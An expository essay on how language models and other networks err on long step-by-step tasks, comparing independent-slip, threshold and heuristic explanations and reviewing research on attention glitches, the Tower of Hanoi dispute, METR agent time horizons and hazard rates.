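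The training strings had 512 symbols, and about 80% of their instructions were "ignore". The transformers could appear to have learned the task perfectly when tested on new strings of the same kind. Liu and colleagues then tested them on sparse strings, with 98% "ignore" instructions, and on dense ones, with 10%. The models made sporadic errors on both, which the researchers called *attention glitches*. Distance alone could not explain the errors, because the latest "write" in a dense string is usually close by. The error rate varied a lot between models whose training differed only in its random elements, and even between stages of the same training run. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory as it reads, made no errors in any of 100 training runs, though it had a twentieth as much training data.

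The transformers' design allows a correct solution, as Liu and colleagues proved for a two-layer network. Including sparse and dense strings in the training worked best, after which 6 of 25 models made no detectable errors. Penalising a model during training for spreading its attention too widely cut errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them. Some models with this sharper attention focused strongly on the wrong "write", such as one near the start of the string. Such an error may be closer to a bug than a slip. Error counts would not reveal the difference. The researchers found it by looking at the attention weights.

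Liu and colleagues suggested that glitches also cause some of the reasoning errors of large language models, but they did not test this. Later work focused on network design. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) showed that state space models, which also keep a running memory, can represent the task for strings of any length. The paper suggests that attention has trouble with the task because attention combines information without regard to order, so it needs a strong position signal to find the latest "write".

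*PaTH Attention* (2025) made that signal depend on the tokens between two positions as well as the distance between them. In tiny one-layer models, this reduced the error rate on sparse strings from 40.3% to 0.0001%. The tiny model with standard attention got only 6.9% wrong on strings like those in its training, but its 40.3% error rate on sparse strings was little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so calling those errors slips would be misleading. In April 2026, *The UNDO Flip-Flop* still described transformers as frequently failing the flip-flop task because of diluted attention.

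### Plus and quus

A deeper objection to calling D's errors slips is that everything D does can be written as one rule: add the columns, and write a wrong digit whenever the hash is below 9. D follows this rule perfectly, so we could say that it computes a function other than addition and never makes a mistake, instead of saying that it adds and sometimes slips.

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about people in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. His example is a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defined a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the sums this person has done fit both quus and plus. The person now answers 125 to 68 + 57. Kripke asked what fact about them makes 125 right and 5 wrong, given what they meant by "plus" in the past.

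Kripke rejected the natural reply that they were disposed all along to answer 125, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions settle which function a person means, then someone who regularly forgets to carry is correctly computing a different function, and nobody ever makes a systematic mistake. He extended the argument to machines, since a machine can break down and its behaviour alone does not settle which of its outputs are breakdowns.

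This applies directly to a network at temperature zero on a deterministic server. As Raju and Netrapalli note, one could in principle give a network every possible input of a certain length and record all its outputs in a table. The network computes the function in that table without error.

### Competence and performance

Linguists have long had to decide when to say that a speaker knows a rule but failed to apply it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, credits the usual answer to Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 distinguished competence from performance. *Competence* is what a system knows, the internal rules and states that explain an ability, while *performance* is what the system does. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" probably still knows the past tense of "swim", but if the same speaker can't understand Mandarin, they lack competence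 in it.

Researchers can apply this distinction by removing a limitation unrelated to the knowledge in question and checking whether the failure goes away. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When they only have to watch, they look longer at objects that float without support. A chimpanzee may never learn to speak because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs but no syntax, which made a lack of competence more likely. Firestone draws a similar conclusion about nine image-recognition networks. They could learn whether two shapes were touching but did little better than chance at judging whether the shapes were the same, and he could find no superficial limitation that would explain the failure.

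The corresponding experiment for a network is to reduce the noise and see whether its answers move towards those of a single procedure. You could give D each sum in nine different wordings and take the most common digit in each column. D's accuracy on ten-digit sums would rise from 39% to over 99%, and its answers would approach those of column addition. B and C would stay at 39%.

A table of D's answers to one wording does not predict this improvement, and each new wording needs a new table. The full rule with the hash does predict it, but that rule is column addition plus a separate condition for departing from it, so it describes a system that adds and sometimes slips. This is a good reason to prefer that description, even though the table fits the same answers.

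This is difficult to apply to real networks. The change must reduce noise without supplying a new method. If a model improves after more training, or after reading an explanation of how to carry, it may have learned the procedure only then. The change must also reduce the right kind of noise. Switching to 32-bit numbers makes answers vary much less between machines, but it would not remove any of D's errors.

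Reducing noise can even make a network with a sound method less accurate. Setting the temperature inside attention to zero gives all the weight to the token with the highest score, so none leaks to the others. Veličković and colleagues warn that this can lower the accuracy of a trained transformer, since the highest score sometimes belongs to the wrong token. In those cases, the change removes the contribution that the right token makes under ordinary attention.

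A heuristic ensemble could also pass the test. If its rules give the right answer only slightly more support than a wrong one, an irrelevant word could change its answer. Combining its answers to several wordings of a problem would then make it more accurate, and the combined answers would approach those of addition within the range its rules cover. The ensemble might differ from addition only on longer numbers.

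The experiment does not refute Kripke either. A function that differs from addition only for numbers longer than anyone will ever test fits every possible result. Kripke also anticipated the reply that people would always give the right sum under ideal conditions, and objected that we cannot say which conditions are ideal without first assuming which function they mean. Firestone acknowledges that the theoretical status of competence is still in dispute. But an observer who wants to predict a network's next error does not need to settle which function "plus" stands for in the network. A description that correctly predicts how the errors change with the prompt's wording, its length or the batch size is useful even if stranger descriptions fit equally well.

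Even if a network's answers became perfect as the noise fell, this would not show which procedure produced them. Raju and Netrapalli point out that a network may have more than one ideal version, because different procedures can solve the same task.

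## How accuracy falls with the number of steps

Longer problems give a network more chances to slip, so several groups have tried to infer the causes of its errors from how its accuracy falls with problem length.

### Independent slips

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps and a system gets each step wrong with probability $p$, the *step error rate*, whatever happens at the other steps. It completes the task without an error with probability

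$$(1-p)^n$$

For the first error to fall on step $k$, the system has to get $k-1$ steps right and then one wrong, which has the probability

$$(1-p)^{k-1}p$$

The step at which the first error occurs follows a geometric distribution. With a step error rate of 1%, the first error comes at step 100 on average, but half the time it comes by step 69. Doubling the length of a task squares the accuracy, so a system that gets 80% of 20-step problems right will get 64% of 40-step problems and 41% of 80-step problems right.

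The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that steps are no harder in long problems than in short ones, that one slip doesn't make another more likely, and that the system never corrects a slip. Real tasks often break these assumptions. *LEAD* (2026) gave language models the solution strategy for two puzzles and found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. The dropped carries that Bie and colleagues studied fit the formula better, provided you count only the borderline columns as steps.

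The formula also becomes inaccurate when results are averaged over several models. In Panda and colleagues' tests, the models got 63% of 5-step problems right on average. A single model with that accuracy would have an error rate of about 9% per step and would almost never get a 95-step problem right. Yet average accuracy at 95 steps was still 20%, presumably because the best models raised the average.

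Even a perfect fit to the formula would not show that the errors are slips, because adders B and C never slip and fit it exactly as well as A does.

### LeCun's argument

The best-known use of the formula is a prediction by Yann LeCun, of New York University and Meta. He was a speaker at a debate on March 24, 2023, announced in New York University's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). In posts about his opening statement, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he let $e$ be the probability that a token leaves the tree of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. LeCun accepted that training could reduce $e$, but thought that a real solution would require models that do not write one token after another. One of his seminar slides, quoted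 in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that errors in real systems are independent or unrecoverable. A comment under the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* gives chain of thought as an example of recovery, since a model can write a wrong answer, notice it and replace it. A model with a step error rate of 1% gets through 500 steps 0.7% of the time, but it would succeed 61% of the time if it repaired nine out of ten errors.

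LeCun could respond that an error the model can still repair has not left the tree of correct answers, so the formula would count only fatal errors. But the chance of a fatal error depends on how well the model can repair its mistakes at that point in the text, and there is no obvious reason for that chance to stay constant.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object to counting every token as a step. They cite measurements in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, while the others become easier to predict as the text grows. If each token in a 1,000-token answer has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, the answer is correct 0.004% of the time, compared with 61% if only 50 of the tokens carry that risk.

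The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around to find the longest task that a model completes with a given success rate $s$:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At a 50% success rate, a model can complete tasks of 69 steps if its step error rate is 1% and 693 steps if it is 0.1%. That improvement would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model do tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues offer this calculation only as an illustration, because the step error rate in their experiments rose as a task went on.

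### One accumulated error instead of many chances

Raju and Netrapalli considered the independent-step formula for their own data and found that it did not fit well. In their theory, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, a problem does not give the model a separate chance of failure at every step. Instead, as described earlier, small errors in attention add up until they cross a threshold. The derivation compares the ideal network with an *effective model*, which has slightly wrong parameters and gives the real model's answers, including the wrong ones. It has three parts:

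1. **The error vector.** Before writing a token, each network computes a list of numbers and then picks the token whose own list is closest. The difference between the two networks' lists is the error vector.
2. **The threshold.** The effective model writes a wrong token if the error vector is longer than a threshold $\tau$. The whole answer is right if even the largest error vector along the way is shorter than $\tau$.
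3. **The spread.** The error vector can point in $q$ relevant directions, which correspond roughly to the plausible wrong tokens. Over all problems of length $c$, the largest error has a normally distributed component in each direction, with a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2c^{2\alpha}$.

The variance grows with length because a wrong parameter in the attention mechanism affects how the model weighs every token in the text. The resulting errors partly cancel if they are unrelated, which makes $\alpha$ ½, but $\alpha$ is 1 if they are all in the same direction. Errors at different steps of one problem also tend to occur together, because a badly computed key early in the text interferes with everything the model writes later.

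Now define $r = q\sigma^2/\tau^2$. The accuracy $a$ is the probability that the sum of the $q$ squared components stays below $\tau^2$, which works out to

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^{2\alpha}}\right), \qquad \gamma(s,x)=\int_0^x t^{s-1}e^{-t}\,dt$$

Here $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function, and $\Gamma(s)$ is the same integral taken to infinity. The product $rc^{2\alpha}$ is the average squared length of the error divided by the squared threshold. When this ratio is much less than 1, the model almost never fails. Raju and Netrapalli set $\alpha$ to 1 and fit only $r$ and $q$ to the data.

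For Gemini 2.5 Pro reversing a list, the best fit was $r = 5.0 \times 10^{-5}$ and $q = 1.8$. If we round $q$ up to 2, the formula becomes simple enough to calculate by hand, because $\Gamma(1)=1$ and $\gamma(1,x)=1-e^{-x}$:

$$a = 1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

For a list of 100 elements, $rc^2$ is 0.5, so the accuracy is $1-e^{-2}$, or 86%. The table below compares this curve with the curve for independent slips, using a step error rate that makes the two agree at 200 elements.

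| Length of list | Threshold model | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.97% | 79% |
| 100 | 86% | 63% |
| 200 | 39% | 39% |
| 400 | 12% | 15% |
| 800 | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 1,600 | 0.78% | 0.06% |

The threshold model stays almost perfect for longer and then falls faster, but at very long lengths it flattens out. To see how it behaves there, note that $x = q/(2rc^{2\alpha})$ is small when $c$ is large. The factor $e^{-t}$ in the integral is then close to 1, so

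$$\gamma(s,x)\approx\int_0^x t^{s-1}\,dt=\frac{x^s}{s}$$

Substituting $s=q/2$ gives

$$a\approx\frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2+1)}\left(\frac{q}{2rc^{2\alpha}}\right)^{q/2}\propto c^{-\alpha q}$$

The paper's main text prints $c^{-2\alpha q}$, which doubles the exponent, but the expansion in its appendix agrees with $c^{-\alpha q}$. In the list example, doubling a very long list therefore divides the accuracy by 4, not by 16.

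In the threshold model, accuracy on very long problems falls as a power law in the number of steps. If slips are independent, each additional step multiplies the accuracy by the same factor, so doubling the number of steps squares an already small number. Accuracy falls more slowly in the threshold model because a correct answer requires only that the overall error happen to be close to zero in all $q$ directions. With $\alpha=1$, doubling the number of steps doubles the spread of the errors and halves the chance of an error close to zero in any given direction.

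The power law would be hard to confirm by experiment. In a test of 200 lists with 1,600 elements each, the threshold model would usually give one or two right answers, and independent slips would usually give none. The power law also depends on the assumption that the largest error has a normal distribution centred on zero, which Raju and Netrapalli chose for simplicity. The two predictions differ much more on short problems. At 50 elements, the threshold model predicts almost no errors, while independent slips predict about 42 in 200.

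### Eight tasks

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which wrote out a chain of thought. They usually tried 200 problems at each length and counted an answer as right only if it contained no mistake. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the characteristic length is $1/\sqrt{r}$, the length at which the average squared error reaches the squared threshold:

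| Task | Length means | Characteristic length | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | Elements | 141 | 1.8 |
| Repeatedly multiply by one number and add another | Repetitions | 132 | 1.0 |
| Choose non-adjacent list elements with the largest sum | Elements | 82 | 13.6 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Moves | 115 | 3.0 |
| Addition, no method given | Digits | Formula fails | – |
| Addition by a prescribed method | Digits | 21 | 0.6 |
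| Addition of binary numbers | Digits | 14 | 8.1 |
| Multiply by 7,869 | Digits of the other number | 11 | 4.8 |

The formula fit the data closely for most combinations of task and model, though it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists. The three models had very different values of $r$ on the same task, and Pro usually had the lowest.

The fits say less about the mechanism. The choices $\alpha=½$ and $\alpha=1$ matched the data equally well on average, so the curves do not reveal whether the errors inside the model cancel or reinforce each other. Raju and Netrapalli preferred 1 because it gave smaller values of $q$, which they could interpret as the number of plausible wrong tokens. This interpretation is doubtful in places. Binary addition has only two digits, but Pro's $q$ for it was 8.1, and on the multiply-and-add task $q$ was 1.0 for Pro and 13.9 for Flash. (The models' working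 contains other tokens besides the digits of the answer, which might account for some of this.)

An experiment with multiplication gives more direct support. If attention confuses similar digits, labelling each digit should help. Raju and Netrapalli told Flash to rewrite both numbers as polynomials, which labelled the hundreds digit, for example, with $x^2$. Flash then did better than Pro with the ordinary prompt, and its value of $r$ fell from 0.022 to 0.0038. But the new prompt also changed the steps of the calculation, so sharper attention may not be the only reason for the improvement.

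### The addition that did not fit

Flash and DeepSeek R1 followed the formula on ordinary addition, but Pro did so only when the prompt prescribed a method. Raju and Netrapalli's theory needs a single effective model with the same parameters at every length, so they suspected that Pro was switching methods when none was prescribed. If Pro adds short numbers by one method and longer ones by another, no such model exists, and its accuracy need not follow one curve.

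We would expect this improvement if the prompt stopped Pro from switching methods. But the prompt also made Pro write out the result of every stage, from reversing the two lists of digits to working through the carries, and this may have fixed a different problem. For instance, Pro might have been using one method throughout that works badly at certain lengths. Comparing its working on sums of different lengths would test more directly whether it switches methods.

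### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N-1$ moves.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to models that write a long chain of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk version almost every time, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero as the number of disks grew. Giving the models an algorithm for the solution did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

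A collapse like this does not require a failure of reasoning, because each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A system with a constant error rate of 0.5% per step would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and 0.6% with ten. On a graph of accuracy against number of disks, the system would seem to reach a sudden limit.

Slips would also explain why the algorithm didn't help, since a model that already has the method gains nothing from being given it. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models must have had the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. Raju and Netrapalli reached a similar conclusion from their own version of the puzzle. They always used ten disks and asked for only the first $c$ moves, so they could lengthen the solution without enlarging the puzzle. They also shuffled the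 disks' labels, to prevent the models from reproducing a memorised solution, and supplied a rule for finding each move. In the fitted curves, accuracy fell to 50% after about 37 moves for DeepSeek R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct. This shows that the models can state the procedure, but not that they follow it when they list the moves themselves. They may also have memorised the program, which is a standard textbook exercise.

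In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues responded to their critics by running DeepSeek R1 at temperature zero. Its accuracy still collapsed, at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. So random token sampling did not cause the collapse, but slips can have other causes, as Adder D shows. The revised paper also reports that models wrote shorter chains of thought as they approached the point of collapse, even though they had room for longer ones, which independent slips would not explain.

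Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first wrong one with ten disks, but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the complete solution for ten, so the model went wrong sooner on the same sequence of moves. A bug triggered by a particular arrangement of the small disks would have caused the first error at the same move both times. If the step error rate were constant, a difference this large could easily arise by chance between two single runs, but not between averages over the 25 runs that Shojaee and colleagues analysed for each puzzle size. The model probably had a higher step error rate with twelve disks, perhaps because it had more disks to keep track of.

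The failures in River Crossing look less like random slips. In this puzzle, several pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The model failed by about the fourth move, even with three pairs, when the solution has only 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of the puzzles in the original study had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, but the failures begin well below that size. A model that can make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing does not have the same error rate per step in both. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the next move, whereas River Crossing requires planning, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models have seen few examples of it. They may have been right that the models had no general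 method for River Crossing, even if the Tower of Hanoi failures were mostly slips.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed how well a model can do the individual moves. GPT-4.1 mini solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The researchers asked for each move in a separate request containing the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They discarded overlong or badly formatted answers and repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

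In preliminary tests of several models, the error rate per step hardly changed as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's earlier failures with twelve disks may therefore have come more from tracking everything in one long answer than from the size of the puzzle. But an outside program passed the position from one request to the next, so the million-move solution does not show that any model can run the whole procedure by itself.

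### Heuristics can produce the same curve

Raju and Netrapalli treat the good fit of their formula as evidence that models run a sound computation with small errors. But a set of heuristics that covers fewer problems as they get longer could produce exactly the same curve.

Suppose a system has no general method for reversing lists, only a huge stock of narrow rules, each of which gives the complete answer for certain lists. Longer lists are less familiar, so fewer rules apply to them. At length $c$, the average list falls under $20{,}000/c^2$ rules, and the number for each list follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare, unrelated events. The system answers correctly if at least one rule applies. The probability that none does is $e^{-20{,}000/c^2}$, so the accuracy is

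$$a=1-e^{-20{,}000/c^2}$$

This is the threshold model with $q=2$ and $r=5\times10^{-5}$, and it reproduces every number in the threshold column above. At 100 elements, an average of two rules cover each list, and 14% of lists have no rule that covers them. The system never slips and fails only on lists that no rule covers. I chose the inverse square to make the two formulas match, and nobody has shown that real rules thin out this way, but a fit to accuracy alone could not distinguish this system from one that slips.

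The models in the real experiments are unlikely to have memorised complete answers, because the disk labels were shuffled and the digits were random. They could still be using narrow rules for single steps, like those of Adder C.

Other formulas can also fit the fall in accuracy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet, adding numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. It plotted 19 curves of accuracy against length. The formula for independent slips at a constant rate fitted none of them, because accuracy stayed high and then dropped too sharply. Four two-parameter formulas that allow for such a drop all fitted about equally well. The one that most often fitted best, on 14 of the 19 curves, has no power-law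 tail.

Hou and colleagues infer that errors at different steps influence each other, but steps could also be independent and harder in longer problems. If the error rate per step is 0.1% in 10-step problems, 0.5% in 50-step problems and 1% in 100-step problems, accuracy falls from 99% to 78% to 37%, and the curve bends in the same way. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) fits a model of step-by-step success to counting tasks and warns that even a good fit does not establish that steps fail independently.

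### Newer models

The models in the Tower of Hanoi dispute and in Raju and Netrapalli's tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the lengths at which they failed no longer show what models can do. These limits varied widely even among 2025 models. When Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers and add them in a single turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps with at least 80% accuracy and GPT-5 completed 2,176.

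Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models, some of them much newer, on counting identical items in a list. Apart from a few isolated errors, Claude Fable 5 gave the exact number for lists of up to 317 items, but it failed almost completely on slightly longer lists. The other models also failed abruptly, each at its own length, with a median of 50 items and a maximum of 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% as the list grew by only a tenth of the length at which the model lost count.

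Independent slips cannot produce such a sudden drop, because they would spread the same fall over a range of lengths about twice the length at which accuracy is 50%. The threshold model can produce a steeper drop, but it would need a $q$ of about 140, ten times the largest value in Raju and Netrapalli's fits, though they did not test counting. In 284 of Dai and Fan's 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated error at a length the model could usually handle. These models do seem to slip occasionally, but an accumulation of independent slips does not explain why they lose count.

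## When the error rate changes during a task

The *hazard rate* at a given step is the probability that a system makes its first error there, given that it got every earlier step right. When slips are independent and equally likely at every step, the hazard rate is constant and equals the step error rate. Slips can also produce a falling or rising hazard rate, so a changing rate does not rule them out.

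### Mixed tasks make the hazard rate fall

Suppose a system attempts 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. It gets each step wrong with a probability of 0.01 in the easy tasks and 0.10 in the hard ones. These rates never change, and the slips are independent. At the first step, the average hazard rate is

$$\tfrac12(0.01)+\tfrac12(0.10)=0.055$$

After 20 steps, the system has made no error in $0.99^{20}$, or 81.8%, of the easy tasks and $0.90^{20}$, or 12.2%, of the hard ones. The hazard rate at the next step is the average over these survivors:

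$$\frac{0.818(0.01)+0.122(0.10)}{0.818+0.122}\approx0.022$$

| Steps completed | Easy tasks without an error | Hard tasks without an error | Hazard rate at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 904 | 349 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 818 | 122 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 605 | 5 | 1.1% |

The hard tasks drop out early and leave mostly easy ones, so the last column alone could give the false impression that the system becomes less error-prone as it goes along.

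Statisticians have known about this effect for decades. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted 2000), Proschan examined air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet aircraft. The failure rate seemed to fall in the pooled data, but it was constant for each aircraft. In *Heterogeneity's ruses* (1985), Vaupel and Yashin describe the same process in ageing populations, where the individuals at highest risk tend to die first. They warn that a policy based on the population's pattern may be wrong if its success depends on how individuals respond.

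### The half-life of a software agent

A recent dispute about AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by taking a series of actions, such as running programs, depends on this effect. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long each of its tasks would take a human expert, then fits a curve to each agent's success rate against that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

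In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord suggested that these curves could be explained by an agent having a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. This would follow if a task consisted of many subtasks and failing any one meant failing the task. The resulting formula is the one for independent slips, with human minutes in place of steps. It gives each agent a half-life, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

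If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. METR had estimated horizons of 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The human results fit less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so their predicted success rate on 12-hour tasks was about 6%, but their actual rate was above 20%.

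In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard rate to change. The probability of getting through a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

and the hazard rate is

$$h(t)=\frac{k}{\lambda}\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{k-1}$$

The scale $\lambda$ stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape parameter $k$ determines whether the hazard rate stays constant ($k=1$), falls ($k<1$) or rises ($k>1$) over time. Hamilton estimated $k$ to be about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, the hazard rate drops by 24% each time the elapsed time doubles, and at 0.37 it drops by 35%. The table shows what this would mean for three systems with the same 50% horizon.

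| Task length | Success at $k=1$ | Success at $k=0.6$ | Success at $k=0.37$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Ord withdrew his hypothesis the next month. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded by the finding that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

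Ord also reported that METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull. In a comparison METR (2026) published in March, the two curves predicted results on held-out groups of tasks about equally well. But they differ at high reliability. According to Ord, the 99% horizon under the Weibull is a twentieth as long as under the log-logistic.

### Why the curve cannot settle it

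In a footnote to a 2025 paper, Ord noted that if some tasks are easier than others per minute, averaging over them makes the hazard rate seem to fall even if it is constant within every task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains that a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can exactly produce any Weibull curve with a $k$ below 1. Zhao simulated such a mixture, and the fitted Weibull curve had a $k$ of 0.532, lower than the typical agent's 0.6. The fitted $k$ could be below 1 even if the hazard rate rose within every task. So Hamilton's estimates are evidence against a single rate for all tasks, but they don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

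Repeated attempts at each task give more information about whether the hazard rate changes. If a task has a constant hazard rate, two successful runs of a 30-minute version require 60 minutes without a failure, the same as one successful run of a 60-minute version. If the risk of failure is concentrated at the start, two short runs face it twice, so the chance that both succeed is lower than the chance that the long run succeeds. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data, in which agents had attempted most tasks several times, and found no sign of a falling hazard rate within tasks. For most of the strongest agents, the rate seemed to rise. But in the newer of METR's two data sets, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

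The comparison also assumes that a model is as accurate on the first steps of a long task as on the same steps of a short one. Zhao tested this with Qwen3-8B on the multiply-and-add task that Raju and Netrapalli had used. In one experiment, the model got every step of a 24-step problem right in 697 of 800 attempts, but it got the same steps right in only 573 when they began a 48-step problem. Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on the first 48 steps of 96-step problems. In another experiment with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the first six steps was no lower in the longer problem, and most of the extra errors came on steps 19 to 24. Because a longer problem makes some of the same steps harder, accuracy can fall faster with length than the hazard rate within any one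 problem would suggest.

Another difficulty with METR's data is that they measure task length in human minutes rather than steps. A minute of a person's work may contain one or dozens of operations that a model can get wrong. METR (2026) warned in January that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because models perform poorly at vision. Tasks of equal length also differ within one domain, so *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives each task its own random amount of extra difficulty.

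The human times are rough measures of task length. METR's March analysis estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For times that researchers estimated without a successful human attempt, the factor is four. If some 10-minute tasks are labelled "an hour" and some hour-long tasks are labelled "10 minutes", the success rate will seem to fall more gradually with length than it really does, which looks like a falling hazard rate.

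A few failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the fitted curve became so much steeper that the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. Failures on these short tasks could be slips, but they could also come from a misread instruction or a broken task, in which case they are weak evidence of how errors build up over steps.

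### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues avoided these problems with a task made of nearly identical steps. They gave the model both the plan and the facts it needed, so it only had to carry out the steps. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with an integer from −99 to 99. At each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and write the new total. If the first word is "alarm" (88) and the second is "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

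They tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, initially without written working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the chance of having every total right fell quickly, dropping below 50% within 15 turns even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to cause that drop, which does not fit the model's nearly perfect start.

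An early mistake makes later totals wrong even if the model adds correctly from then on. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a series of records and raised one number in its earlier output by 10. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. To exclude such inherited errors, Sinha and colleagues marked each update separately. If a model has a total of 50 instead of 57 and the next word is worth −64, −14 counts as correct. Accuracy still fell as the turns went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

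Models remained almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The trends were much the same at temperature zero, so random token sampling does not explain them.

### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

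Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for an error rate that rises during a task. Models might do worse simply because the text gets longer, or they might *self-condition*, meaning that their own earlier mistakes in the text make further mistakes more likely. A language model learns to produce likely continuations, and the likely continuation of a list full of wrong totals may be another wrong total.

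Checking whether runs that already contain a mistake go on to contain more would not be enough to show that the error rate changes during a task. If each step is marked separately, as in Sinha and colleagues' work, this pattern would appear both in the mixture of easy and hard tasks above and in an invented system with a step error rate of 1% until its first slip and 10% from then on.

| Measurement | Mixed tasks, no effect of earlier slips | Equal tasks, earlier slips cause more |
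|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate at step 1 | 5.5% | 1% |
| Hazard rate at step 21 | 2.2% | 1% |
| Error rate over all runs at step 1 | 5.5% | 1% |
| Error rate over all runs at step 21 | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| Error rate at step 21 in runs with an earlier error | 8.5% | 10% |
| Effect of planting an error in a clean run | None | Error rate rises from 1% to 10% |

Runs with an earlier error do much worse in both columns. With mixed tasks, this is only because most runs with an earlier error are on hard tasks. Inserting an error into a run distinguishes the two cases, because it changes the history without changing the task.

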